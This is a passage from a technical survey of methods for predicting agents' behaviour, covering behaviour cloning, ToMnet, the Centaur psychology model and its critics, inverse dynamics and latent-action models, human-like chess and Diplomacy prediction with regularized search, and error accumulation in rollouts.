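where πᵢ is person i's policy and wᵢ(s) is that person's share of the recorded visits to s. Suppose that two people pass through two junctions, and that the streets rejoin between them. One person always goes left at both junctions and accounts for 70 of the 100 recorded journeys. The other always goes right at both. The clone gives left a probability of 0.7 at each junction, which matches the record. But when it simulates whole journeys, 42 per cent of them combine a left with a right (0.7 × 0.3, in either order), and neither person ever makes such a journey.

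### Using an individual's past

The observer can do better by conditioning on what this particular person has already done. In the example of the two junctions, the first turn reveals who is walking, and the second turn is then certain. When the evidence is weaker, the prediction is still an average over policies, but with weights that depend on the person's past:

p(a | s, past) = Σᵢ P(i | past) πᵢ(a|s).

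Say half the walkers in a town go left with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.5. The average is 0.7, as before, although no individual has that probability. Bayes' rule gives the following predictions for a newcomer:

| Turns seen so far | Probability that the newcomer is a 0.9 walker | Probability that the next turn is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One right | 0.17 | 0.57 |
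| Three rights | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Three lefts | 0.85 | 0.84 |

This calculation assumes that the observer already knows what kinds of walker exist. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network to learn this from the behaviour of many agents. Their system, ToMnet, makes a prediction in three steps:

1. A *character net* reads past episodes of one agent's behaviour. It turns each episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result is the *character embedding*, a summary of what distinguishes this agent from others.
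2. A *mental-state net* reads the current episode up to the present moment, together with the character embedding, and produces a second summary.
3. A *prediction net* combines both summaries with the current state. It gives a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will end up taking each object in the scene, and a map of where the agent is likely to spend its time.

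Training minimises the log-loss on the next action plus similar losses for the objects and the map, without any labels for the agents' characters or goals. The summaries come to contain whatever helps reduce those losses.

The simplest test used agents that ignored their surroundings and chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent had a single favourite move, so an ideal observer who had seen an agent move once would give a probability of about 0.96 that it would repeat that move. In a more erratic population, the observer would give a probability of only 0.25, slightly above the 0.20 expected by chance. ToMnet learned to approximate the ideal observer's predictions for the population it was trained on. It predicted agents from other populations less well, unless it had also been trained on those populations.

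The next agents pursued goals in an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object and planned the best route to it, with a small penalty for every move. Before seeing any of an agent's past moves, ToMnet predicted behaviour that was sensible for the population as a whole, such as moving out of corners, but no preference for any object. After seeing a few snapshots of one agent's past moves, it predicted that the agent would head for the pink object. It also correctly predicted that the same agent would take the blue object if walled in with only that one, because taking any object ended the episode and avoided further penalties for moving.

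In a variant, a fifth of the agents received a much larger penalty for each move and usually took the closest object. If an agent had once made a long detour to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was nearby next time. The detour is strong evidence that the agent prefers orange, whereas the agent could equally have taken the green object because it was close.

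Harder agents were themselves neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on 120 agents that it had never seen. The losses show how much each kind of history contributed to predicting the next action:

| Information available to ToMnet | Average log-loss | Typical probability given to the true action |
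|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| State and current episode | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| State and past episodes | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| State, current episode and past episodes | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| The same, with characters shuffled between agents | 1.69 | 0.18 |

The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities. Guessing evenly among five moves would give 0.20, so using the wrong agent's character was worse than guessing.

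ToMnet also separated the agents without memory into two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about, one that explored by following walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left. In another experiment, objects sometimes swapped places where the agent couldn't see them. ToMnet, which could see the whole grid, correctly predicted that the agent would still head for the old location. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps.

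However, the new agents came from the same populations as the training agents, and all of them acted in small grids that the observer could see completely. These experiments show that a network can learn to place an individual within a population it was trained on, but they give little evidence of how well it would handle a different kind of agent.

### Cloning people in psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied behaviour cloning to people on a much larger scale. They collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments and wrote them out as plain text. A typical transcript contains the instructions for a game with two slot machines, followed by each choice and the points it earned. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices, and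 called the resulting model Centaur. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

Centaur's training is behaviour cloning in the strict sense, because the log-loss covers only the participant's responses in each transcript. The transcript includes the participant's earlier choices, so Centaur can adapt to an individual without a separate character net.

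Binz and colleagues held back 10 per cent of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on new versions of familiar experiments and on a kind of experiment absent from the training data. The comparison models were the original Llama and specialised cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Lower losses are better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
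|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

These losses mean that, for new participants, Centaur typically gave a probability of 0.64 to the choice the participant made, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a cognitive model.

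The tests in the later rows require different amounts of generalisation. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task structure, which was already in the training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers should examine the training data carefully before interpreting results like these. The three-option game is a larger change, although the training data included games with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning is the most demanding of these tests because Binz and colleagues deliberately excluded such problems from training.

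The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the cognitive models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit these models to each participant and test them on other choices by the same person. Here the models have to predict new people, while Centaur can learn about each new person from the transcript. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from making better use of each person's past behaviour rather than from a better account of how people think.

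### What the critics of Centaur found

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, questioned whether Centaur uses information about the task at all. They found that much of its advantage over the cognitive models came from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur predicted better than those models even without any description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks without the choice history.

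Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two when everything except the choices was removed. When the instructions were replaced with an order to always answer "J", Centaur continued to predict what the participants had done.

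The test with the false order is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant and the rest of the transcript shows someone who keeps pressing other keys. A good predictor would soon give more weight to that behaviour than to the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it makes some use of the task. But the tests with missing text show that a low log-loss doesn't establish how a model arrived at its predictions. An observer who sees that the walker usually repeats yesterday's turn can predict the next one well without knowing about the café.

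An observer can legitimately use an agent's earlier choices to predict its next one in an ongoing experiment, but a psychologist who wants to simulate an experiment before running it has no earlier choices to copy.

Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which one of two slot machines pays more often, until the odds suddenly reverse. Suppose a player chooses machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change, and chooses machine 2 for the next 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is wrong only once in 99 predictions, but when it plays the game itself, it never switches machines.

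Centaur then played such a game for 100 rounds, with a reversal halfway and its own choices fed back into the text. On average it switched machines only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting individual choices but switched more convincingly. The comparison was with a simple learning model, not human players, so this result alone doesn't show how far Centaur is from people.

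Their second task, the "horizon task", did use human data. In this task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this difference when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation and reported that Centaur succeeded, with an average reward of 54.1 compared with 52.8 for people, and a similar tendency to seek information. The disagreement may come partly from the different statistics, since a simulated player can match people's average reward without changing its strategy when people do. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and generated choices more like theirs.

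Other critics object to treating Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary by Pirolli and co-authors, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* disputes the theoretical claims but praises the collection of experiments as a resource. According to the University of Bristol, the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics cited its ability to recall more digits than people can and to respond at superhuman speed.

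Liu and Ding's findings have drawn little direct reply. When Centaur came out, Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that it needed validation by outside researchers, and the team made it freely available for that purpose. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators had not answered its questions about the findings before publication. Chris Burr, an Alan Turing Institute researcher not involved in either study, told Live Science that the broader programme was "not refuted", since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the text intact, but he thought Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof.

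Centaur is strong evidence that behaviour cloning can predict people's next choices across many experiments, including some it wasn't trained on. The evidence that Centaur can stand in for participants is mixed at best.

### When a clone mistakes an effect for a cause

A clone can also predict well for a reason that makes it useless as an agent. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. A network learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the lamp. The driver brakes because of pedestrians and other cars, but the lamp is a much simpler clue, because when it is on, the driver is usually still braking.

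Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames out of every 200, and the lamp follows one frame behind. A clone that brakes exactly when the lamp is on is wrong only on the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it stops, so it is right 99 per cent of the time. But if this clone drives the car, it never brakes, because it waits for the lamp, and the lamp comes on only after braking.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the clones' input. The clones performed worse despite having more information. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the lamp predicts braking equally well in all of them.

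They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find out which subset contains the real causes by running a few trials in the environment or asking the expert some questions. A recording alone usually isn't enough to identify the causes, since the lamp and the pedestrian could each explain the recorded behaviour.

The lamp is good evidence for an observer who only wants to predict what a real driver will do in the next frame. It becomes unreliable when the observer simulates a longer drive, covers the lamp, or asks what the driver would do if the lamp were broken. The rule of repeating the previous choice fails for a similar reason. It treats the last action as though it caused the next one, when both came from the player's belief about which machine was paying.

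### Recordings without actions

Behaviour cloning requires a record of the agent's actions, but many recordings show only the resulting states. A video of someone playing a computer game usually doesn't include the keys they pressed. The observer then has to infer each action from the states before and after it.

The answer follows from the product of the two models. In state s, the probability that the agent takes action a and arrives at s' is π(a|s) T(s'|s,a). Dividing by the total for all actions gives

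p(a|s,s') = π(a|s) T(s'|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) T(s'|s,b)

where b runs over the possible actions. The denominator is the same for every a, so

p(a|s,s') ∝ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

Bayes' rule combines the two models, with the agent model as the prior and the world model as the likelihood. Suppose someone sees the walker at the square but didn't see which way they turned. A right turn leads there with probability 0.2 and a left turn with probability 0.1, so based on the world model alone, the probability that the walker turned right is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. But in the agent model, this walker turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities from the two models gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for left and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for right, so left is the better guess, with probability 0.07/0.13 = 0.54.

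Only a left turn leads to the café, so if the walker turns up there, any agent model that gives a left turn some probability implies that the walker turned left. The agent model matters most when several actions could have produced the same result.

An inverse dynamics model is usually a network that learns p(a|s,s') directly from recordings that do include actions. It therefore absorbs the habits of whoever made those recordings. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Expert State Sequences*, show where the habits enter. In a small world, a learner can keep one table of how often each combination of state, action and next state has occurred. Say a neighbour explores the junction by going left 100 times and right 100 times:

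| Turn | Café | Library | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the world model. For example, the probability of reaching the square after a left turn is 10/100 = 0.1. Dividing each count by its column total gives the inverse dynamics model, in which the probability that someone who reached the square turned right is 20/30 = 0.67. The world model is correct for anyone, but the inverse dynamics model is correct only for people who turn left and right equally often, as the neighbour does. For our walker, it favours the wrong turn.

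### Labelling video with a small budget

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, used an inverse dynamics model to learn the computer game Minecraft from online video. They paid contractors 20 dollars an hour to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They trained the model on about 2,000 hours of this play, which cost about 40,000 dollars. It identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy and explained 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movements. The researchers thought that 2,000 dollars' worth of recordings would have been enough for most of their results.

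"Video PreTraining" used an inverse dynamics model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video with the players' actions, then trained a policy on it by behaviour cloning. The policy learned to cut down trees and craft simple tools. After further training with reinforcement learning, it sometimes made a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long series of steps.

The method works because labelling an action is much easier than predicting it. The inverse dynamics model is given the frames after an action as well as those before it, and in Minecraft most actions have visible effects. It can identify a left turn from the movement of the view, without modelling why the player turned. The contractors also played the same game as the people in the videos, so their habits were a reasonable prior where the frames were ambiguous. The model would probably make more mistakes if the two groups were less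 similar, or if the game's actions had fewer visible effects.

### Fitting a policy through the world model

The observer wants to know the actions to learn the agent model, but inferring them with Bayes' rule seems to require an agent model already. One solution is to start with a guess and improve it repeatedly.

Suppose the observer has the world model but never sees which way the walker turns, and knows only that the walker ended 63 mornings at the café, 24 at the library and 13 at the square. The walker turned left on all 63 café mornings and right on all 24 library mornings. If the observer starts by assuming that the walker goes left half the time, Bayes' rule attributes one third of the square mornings to left turns. That makes about 67.3 left turns in total, so the new estimate is 0.673. Using this as the prior gives 69.6 left turns, and another round gives 69.9. The estimate settles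 at the correct figure, 0.7.

Labelling each morning once with the neighbour's inverse dynamics model gives a different result. The model labels all 13 mornings at the square "right", so the estimate stays at 0.63.

*Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2023) applies the first idea to simulated robots. Its method, AIME, first learns a world model from a robot's own experience, where the actions are known. It then freezes the world model and trains a policy on recordings of an expert controlling the same body, which don't include the actions. The policy proposes actions, and the world model scores how likely the recorded observations would be if the robot had taken those actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise this score. As in the walker example, multiplying the policy's probability for an action by the world model's probability for the next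 state gives the probability of both together.

Zhang and colleagues compared AIME with BCO(0), which trains an inverse dynamics model, labels the expert's recordings once and clones the result. On a two-legged robot, AIME did better whether the recordings contained the full state, only the joint positions, or camera images. With images alone, it did about as well as BCO(0) did with the full state. On a robot cheetah, AIME did better only when the recordings hid part of the state, and by a smaller margin. In some of the expert's flips, the cheetah spends much of its time in the air, where its actions make little difference, so the recordings contain few useful clues.

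Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for AIME's advantage over the inverse dynamics model. First, a world model learns from whole sequences of observations, while the inverse dynamics model learns only from short clips. Second, AIME looks for actions that lead to the same outcome, whether or not the expert took them. A camera can't always show exactly what the expert did. If a person pushes against a wall, for example, the wall doesn't move however hard they push.

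This second reason makes AIME better suited to imitation than to observation. A robot that has to copy a flip can choose any actions that produce it, but an observer who wants to know which actions the expert took would need other evidence, such as a prior from the expert's earlier behaviour.

### Learning a code for actions

Most online video comes without recorded actions, and often there is no agent with a similar body whose actions are known. *Latent-action models* try to learn actions from such video without labels. One network takes two successive frames and compresses the difference between them into a short code. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Because the code is short, it has room only for the most useful information missing from the earlier frame, which researchers hope is the agent's action. A policy can then learn to predict the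 codes, and a small labelled dataset can be used to match each code to a real action.

Other things also change between frames, and the code may capture those instead. For example, a camera at the walker's junction might film passing buses as well as the walker. If the code has only two values and the largest change in the picture is whether a bus is passing, the code that best predicts the next frame will record the bus and not the walker.

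*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version of these models in which all relationships are linear. It shows that this version is closely related to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. The simplified model captures whichever accounts for more of the variation between frames, actions or background motion. The choice of videos therefore matters a great deal, as does removing irrelevant motion from them.

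Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found the same problem in larger networks. An established latent-action method performed poorly on simulated robots with moving backgrounds and other distractions. Changes to the method improved its codes about eightfold, measured by how well a linear predictor could recover the true actions from them. Giving the model the true actions for as little as 2.5 per cent of the data while it learned the codes improved the final policies by a factor of 4.2 on average.

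If the code has already left out the walker to make room for the bus, labels added later can't restore the walker.

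## Predicting agents that think ahead

Behaviour cloning predicts an action without working out where the action leads. Suppose a fence goes up across the left-hand street, out of sight of the junction. A clone of the walker still assigns left a probability of 0.7, because the junction looks the same. If the walker has heard about the fence and plans ahead, an observer with an up-to-date map can predict the next turn better than the clone. A world model can therefore help predict the agent's next action as well as its consequences.

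Researchers can measure how much this helps in board games, because the rules supply an exact world model. In chess, T(s'|s,a) is 1 for the position that a move produces and 0 for every other position, so any error in predicting the next move must come from the agent model. People and programs still have to estimate how good a move is, because neither can follow every continuation to the end of the game.

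### Cloning chess players

Chess programs that look for the best move predict people's moves rather badly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared two such programs, Stockfish and Leela, with Maia, a set of neural networks trained to imitate human players. Stockfish searches through a huge number of continuations, and Leela combines search with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Maia learned from games on the website Lichess, which rates players by skill. The average rating there was about 1500, and one player in ten was above 2000. The researchers trained a separate network on 12 million games for each of nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900.

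Every model predicted moves in about 500,000 positions per band, excluding the opening moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. A prediction counted as correct if the model's first choice was the move the player made.

| Model | Highest accuracy in any band | Band where this occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100 players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 players | 52.2% | 1700 |
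| Maia trained on 1900 players | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 5 moves deep | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, looking 1 move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |

(A "move" here is one player's turn, which chess programmers call a *ply*.)

Chess websites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how deep it searches. The engine then plays worse, but not more like a weak person, since every version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. Each Maia model predicted moves best near the rating it was trained on. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, so human mistakes are partly predictable.

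Later models improved on these figures. A separate network for each band can give inconsistent predictions from one band to the next, as *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) points out, and *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game as a sentence whose words are moves, and trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately. All of these have results on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

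| Model | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the band nearest the player's rating | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

A chess position, with a few details such as castling rights, fully describes the state of the game, but it leaves out some of what influences the player. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when the model also received the previous seven positions, which may reveal a plan or a weakness. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no significant further gain.

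### Adding search to a clone

With unlimited data, a clone wouldn't need search, because the players' recorded moves already reflect any planning. But most positions in the middle of a game are new, and a clone may give a high probability to a natural-looking move that loses the queen. A player who looks a few moves ahead will avoid that move, and an observer can correct the clone by looking ahead too.

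Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a way to do this. Let π_imitation(a) be the clone's probability for move a, and let Q(a) be the value that search assigns to the move. The prediction is the policy p that maximises

Σₐ p(a) Q(a) − λ KL(p‖π_imitation).

The first term favours moves with high values. The second, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from the clone, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total, which requires Q(a) − λ log(p(a)/π_imitation(a)) to be the same for every move. Rearranging gives

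p(a) ∝ π_imitation(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

If the clone gives every move the same probability, only the exponential remains, which is the Boltzmann choice rule often used to infer goals.

Suppose a clone gives a safe move a probability of 0.6 and a sharp, attacking move 0.4. Search values the safe move at 0.5 and the sharp one at 0.7. With λ = 0.2, the difference in value multiplies the odds of the sharp move by exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. Other values of λ give:

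| λ | Probability of the sharp move |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (clone alone) | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 |

The sharp move becomes the first choice only when λ is below about 0.49. Above that, search still changes the probabilities, and so would change the log-loss, but it doesn't affect move-matching accuracy, which depends only on the first choice.

### Fitting λ

The observer can fit λ by trying several values on recorded moves that the clone wasn't trained on and keeping the value with the lowest log-loss. At the best value, the average Q of the moves people chose equals the average Q under the model's predicted probabilities.

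For example, if players chose the sharp move in 55 of 100 positions like the one above, the best λ would be 0.33. If they chose it in 40, the clone's prediction would already be correct, so the best λ would be infinite. If they chose it in only 30, they would be playing it less often than the clone predicts, even though it scores better in search, and no positive λ would improve on the clone.

λ has the same units as Q, so a value fitted to one scoring system can't be carried over to another. It may also differ between groups of players. Jacob and colleagues didn't fit it by a formula in chess and Go. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one continuation at a time and favours moves that have high estimated values or that the clone considers likely. The share of continuations that begin with a given move serves as its predicted probability. This approximately solves a close variant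 of the problem above, with the two policies swapped in the divergence. A constant in the search controls the clone's influence, and the researchers compared five settings of it.

### Which players search helps to predict

They explored about 50 continuations per position. The values of λ below are approximate conversions of their settings, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1:

| Players predicted | Clone alone | Best result with search | λ for the best result | Result with λ near 0.07 |
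|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 0.7 | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 0.7 | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 0.3 | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 0.3 | 57.1% |

Prediction improves clearly for the strongest group of chess players but only very slightly for the weakest. The best λ is also lower for stronger players, which fits the idea that they respond to smaller differences in value. With the lowest λ tested, prediction was worse than with the clone alone for every group, and the drop was largest for the weakest players.

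This probably explains why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. According to Jacob and colleagues, the earlier work used a standard engine's settings, which are meant to find strong moves.

Search also improves accuracy more when players have more time. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points of accuracy in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in games of fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move. The last figure is uncertain because there were few such games. Still, the clone and the rating band are the same in all three cases, so the trend is good evidence that search captures the players' own planning.

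Allie shows a similar pattern. Its search covers more continuations in positions where the model predicts a person would think longer. Search improved its predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher, so the overall gain was just 0.2 points.

Search had a much larger effect on playing strength than on move prediction. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play 7,483 games against people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed like a 2136 player without search and like a 2528 player with it. A single serious blunder can easily lose a game but barely affects the share of moves predicted correctly.

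### Search on top of a better clone

Maia-3 predicts moves better without search than Allie does with it, so a better clone can provide at least some of the benefit of search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests whether search still helps when the clone is Maia-3. Stockfish evaluates Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, and a small network then adjusts their probabilities. The network learns from human moves how much weight to give the evaluations, so there is no single λ to choose.

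For players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 61.1 to 68.2 per cent. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the moves played rose from 0.31 to 0.40. To find out how much of the improvement came from search, Carlson trained smaller versions on identical data with and without Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations reduced the log-loss by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6 per cent for those above 3000.

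Part of this gain may come from a gap in Maia-3's training. All players above 2600 together contributed only as much data as a single 100-point band lower down, so the clone had little chance to learn how the very best players differ from excellent ones. In Go, where the clone was trained to imitate professionals, search reduced the loss by about 2 per cent for professionals and had almost no effect for strong amateurs. The gain was similar for games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it can't come simply from professionals memorising modern engines' moves.

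*Matilda* had no Stockfish evaluations for players below 2500, and between 2500 and 2800 it had them only for slower games, which were a small share of the total. The small overall gains in those bands are therefore weak evidence about whether search is useful below 2800.

Between 76 and 98 per cent of the raw data for players above 3000 came from declared engines or from accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. If Carlson hadn't removed them, Stockfish would have looked like an excellent model of human players because many of the players were engines. After filtering, the test for this band covered 105 players.

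Even among players rated above 2800, the gain from search was very uneven. *Matilda*'s log-loss was 34.5 per cent lower than Maia-3's when the player chose Stockfish's top-ranked move, but 3.8 per cent higher when the player chose anything else, which happened about half the time. Search therefore improves the average prediction but makes the model worse at predicting departures from the best move. An observer who mainly wants to anticipate mistakes may prefer the clone, Maia-3.

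### Searching too deeply

A more accurate search can produce a worse prediction of what players will do. In the earlier example of the safe and sharp moves, the sharp move might look worth 0.7 to anyone who searches three plies ahead, while a strong reply five plies ahead reduces its real value to 0.2. Players who search only three plies ahead and follow the formula with λ = 0.2 would choose the sharp move with probability 0.64. An observer who searches five plies ahead with the same λ would predict that they choose it with probability 0.13.

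The observer's average log-loss is then 1.37, compared with 0.77 for the clone alone and 0.65 for a search of the right depth. The deeper search evaluates the position correctly but mispredicts what the players will do. Raising λ would reduce this error, but it would also discard useful information in positions where the two searches agree.

The right planning depth depends on the people and the game. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) cites a study of one board game which inferred that people plan between 4 and 6 plies ahead, with more expert players planning further. For unfamiliar games, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared people's moves with those of a shallow "Intuitive Gamer" model and an "Expert Gamer" model. The shallow model generally ranked people's moves near the top.

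Search depth seems to matter less for the strongest players. When Carlson replaced Stockfish's evaluations with ones from a search seven plies deeper, the gain over Maia-3 hardly changed for players rated 2800 to 3000 and grew by 1.9 points for those rated above 3000.

### Diplomacy and the values of other players

A search to the right depth can still use the wrong values. For example, a chess player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may avoid a risky move that an engine rates highly. In games with several players, the value of an action also depends on what everyone else does.

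Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, so it is hard to succeed without some cooperation. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program called DipNet to imitate human play, using more than 150,000 human games. Later researchers built stronger programs by adding search or having programs play against themselves.

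Jacob and colleagues adapted their method to this game as piKL. The program considers up to 30 likely actions for each player. It repeatedly samples an action for everyone, updates the average value of each player's options against the others' sampled actions, and recalculates every policy, using λ to keep it close to the clone. It looks only one turn ahead, then uses a network trained on human games to estimate how the game will end. So even with exact rules, the program needs agent models of the other six players to estimate the value of one player's action.

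With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than search without such a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent better, but it was less accurate than the clone. So search made the program stronger but, unlike in chess and Go, didn't clearly improve its predictions, perhaps partly because it looked only one turn ahead.

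Programs that learned by playing against themselves were far worse at predicting people. One that started from scratch predicted 29.1 per cent of orders, and one that started from a model trained to imitate human play predicted 37.8 per cent. Their values suited games against copies of themselves, and those copies don't have to share human conventions about when to cooperate.

Using a single λ also assumes that all players stay equally close to the clone's play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a probability distribution over λ. One can read each value as a type of player, with high values for conventional players and low values for those who pursue the highest score. The paper's program, Diplodocus, uses this distribution to model all the players but chooses its own moves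 with a low λ.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero, a program that negotiates in English in the full game, scored over twice the human average in an online league. These results show that a program can play well with people, but this is only indirect evidence that it predicts them well.

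Diplodocus often chose moves unlike those people make. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, observed that Diplodocus often abandoned areas people would think it vital to defend and pushed into others that were easier to hold. To predict a human player, an observer should therefore use the program's model of people rather than the policy it plays.

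## Predicting many steps ahead

Outside board games, an observer has to chain many predictions from an imperfect agent model and an imperfect world model to forecast a car's position in eight seconds or what a walker will do over the next 50 mornings. An error too small to notice in one prediction can then dominate the forecast.

### Running the two models forward

The observer makes such a forecast with rollouts:

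1. Start from the current state, with any history that matters.
2. Draw an action from the agent model's probabilities.
3. Draw the next state from the world model's probabilities for that state and action.
4. Add both to the history and return to step 2, until the rollout has H steps. H is the *horizon*.
5. Run many rollouts and count how often the event of interest occurs.

Step 2 requires a random draw, not the most likely action. If the observer always picked the most likely turn, the simulated walker would go left on all 50 mornings, which has a probability of about 2 in 100 million under the agent model. If the observer is unsure which of several people is walking, they should draw one person at the start of each rollout and keep that person to the end, so that the rollout doesn't mix different people's habits.

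More rollouts reduce the sampling error, but not the error caused by flaws in the agent model or the world model. For an event with a probability of one half, the standard error is about 0.09 with 32 rollouts and 0.005 with 10,000.

### How errors add up

*Total variation* measures the distance between two probability distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose the agent model gives left a probability of 0.75 when the true probability is 0.70. The distance is (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05. With a perfect world model, the forecast for the café, the library and the square becomes 0.675, 0.20 and 0.125 instead of 0.63, 0.24 and 0.13. The distance between these forecasts is 0.045, which is slightly smaller because both turns sometimes lead to the square.

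Let ε_π be the agent model's average distance from the agent's policy at each step, and let ε_m be the world model's average distance from the true transition probabilities. Both averages are taken over the situations the agent actually encounters.

Now imagine drawing a true trajectory and a simulated one side by side. If two distributions are a distance d apart, one can draw from both together so that the results differ with probability only d. While the two trajectories are still identical, both models face a situation from the agent's real life. The chance that the trajectories separate at a given step is therefore at most ε_π + ε_m. Adding this up over H steps gives

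distance between true and simulated trajectories ≤ H(ε_π + ε_m).

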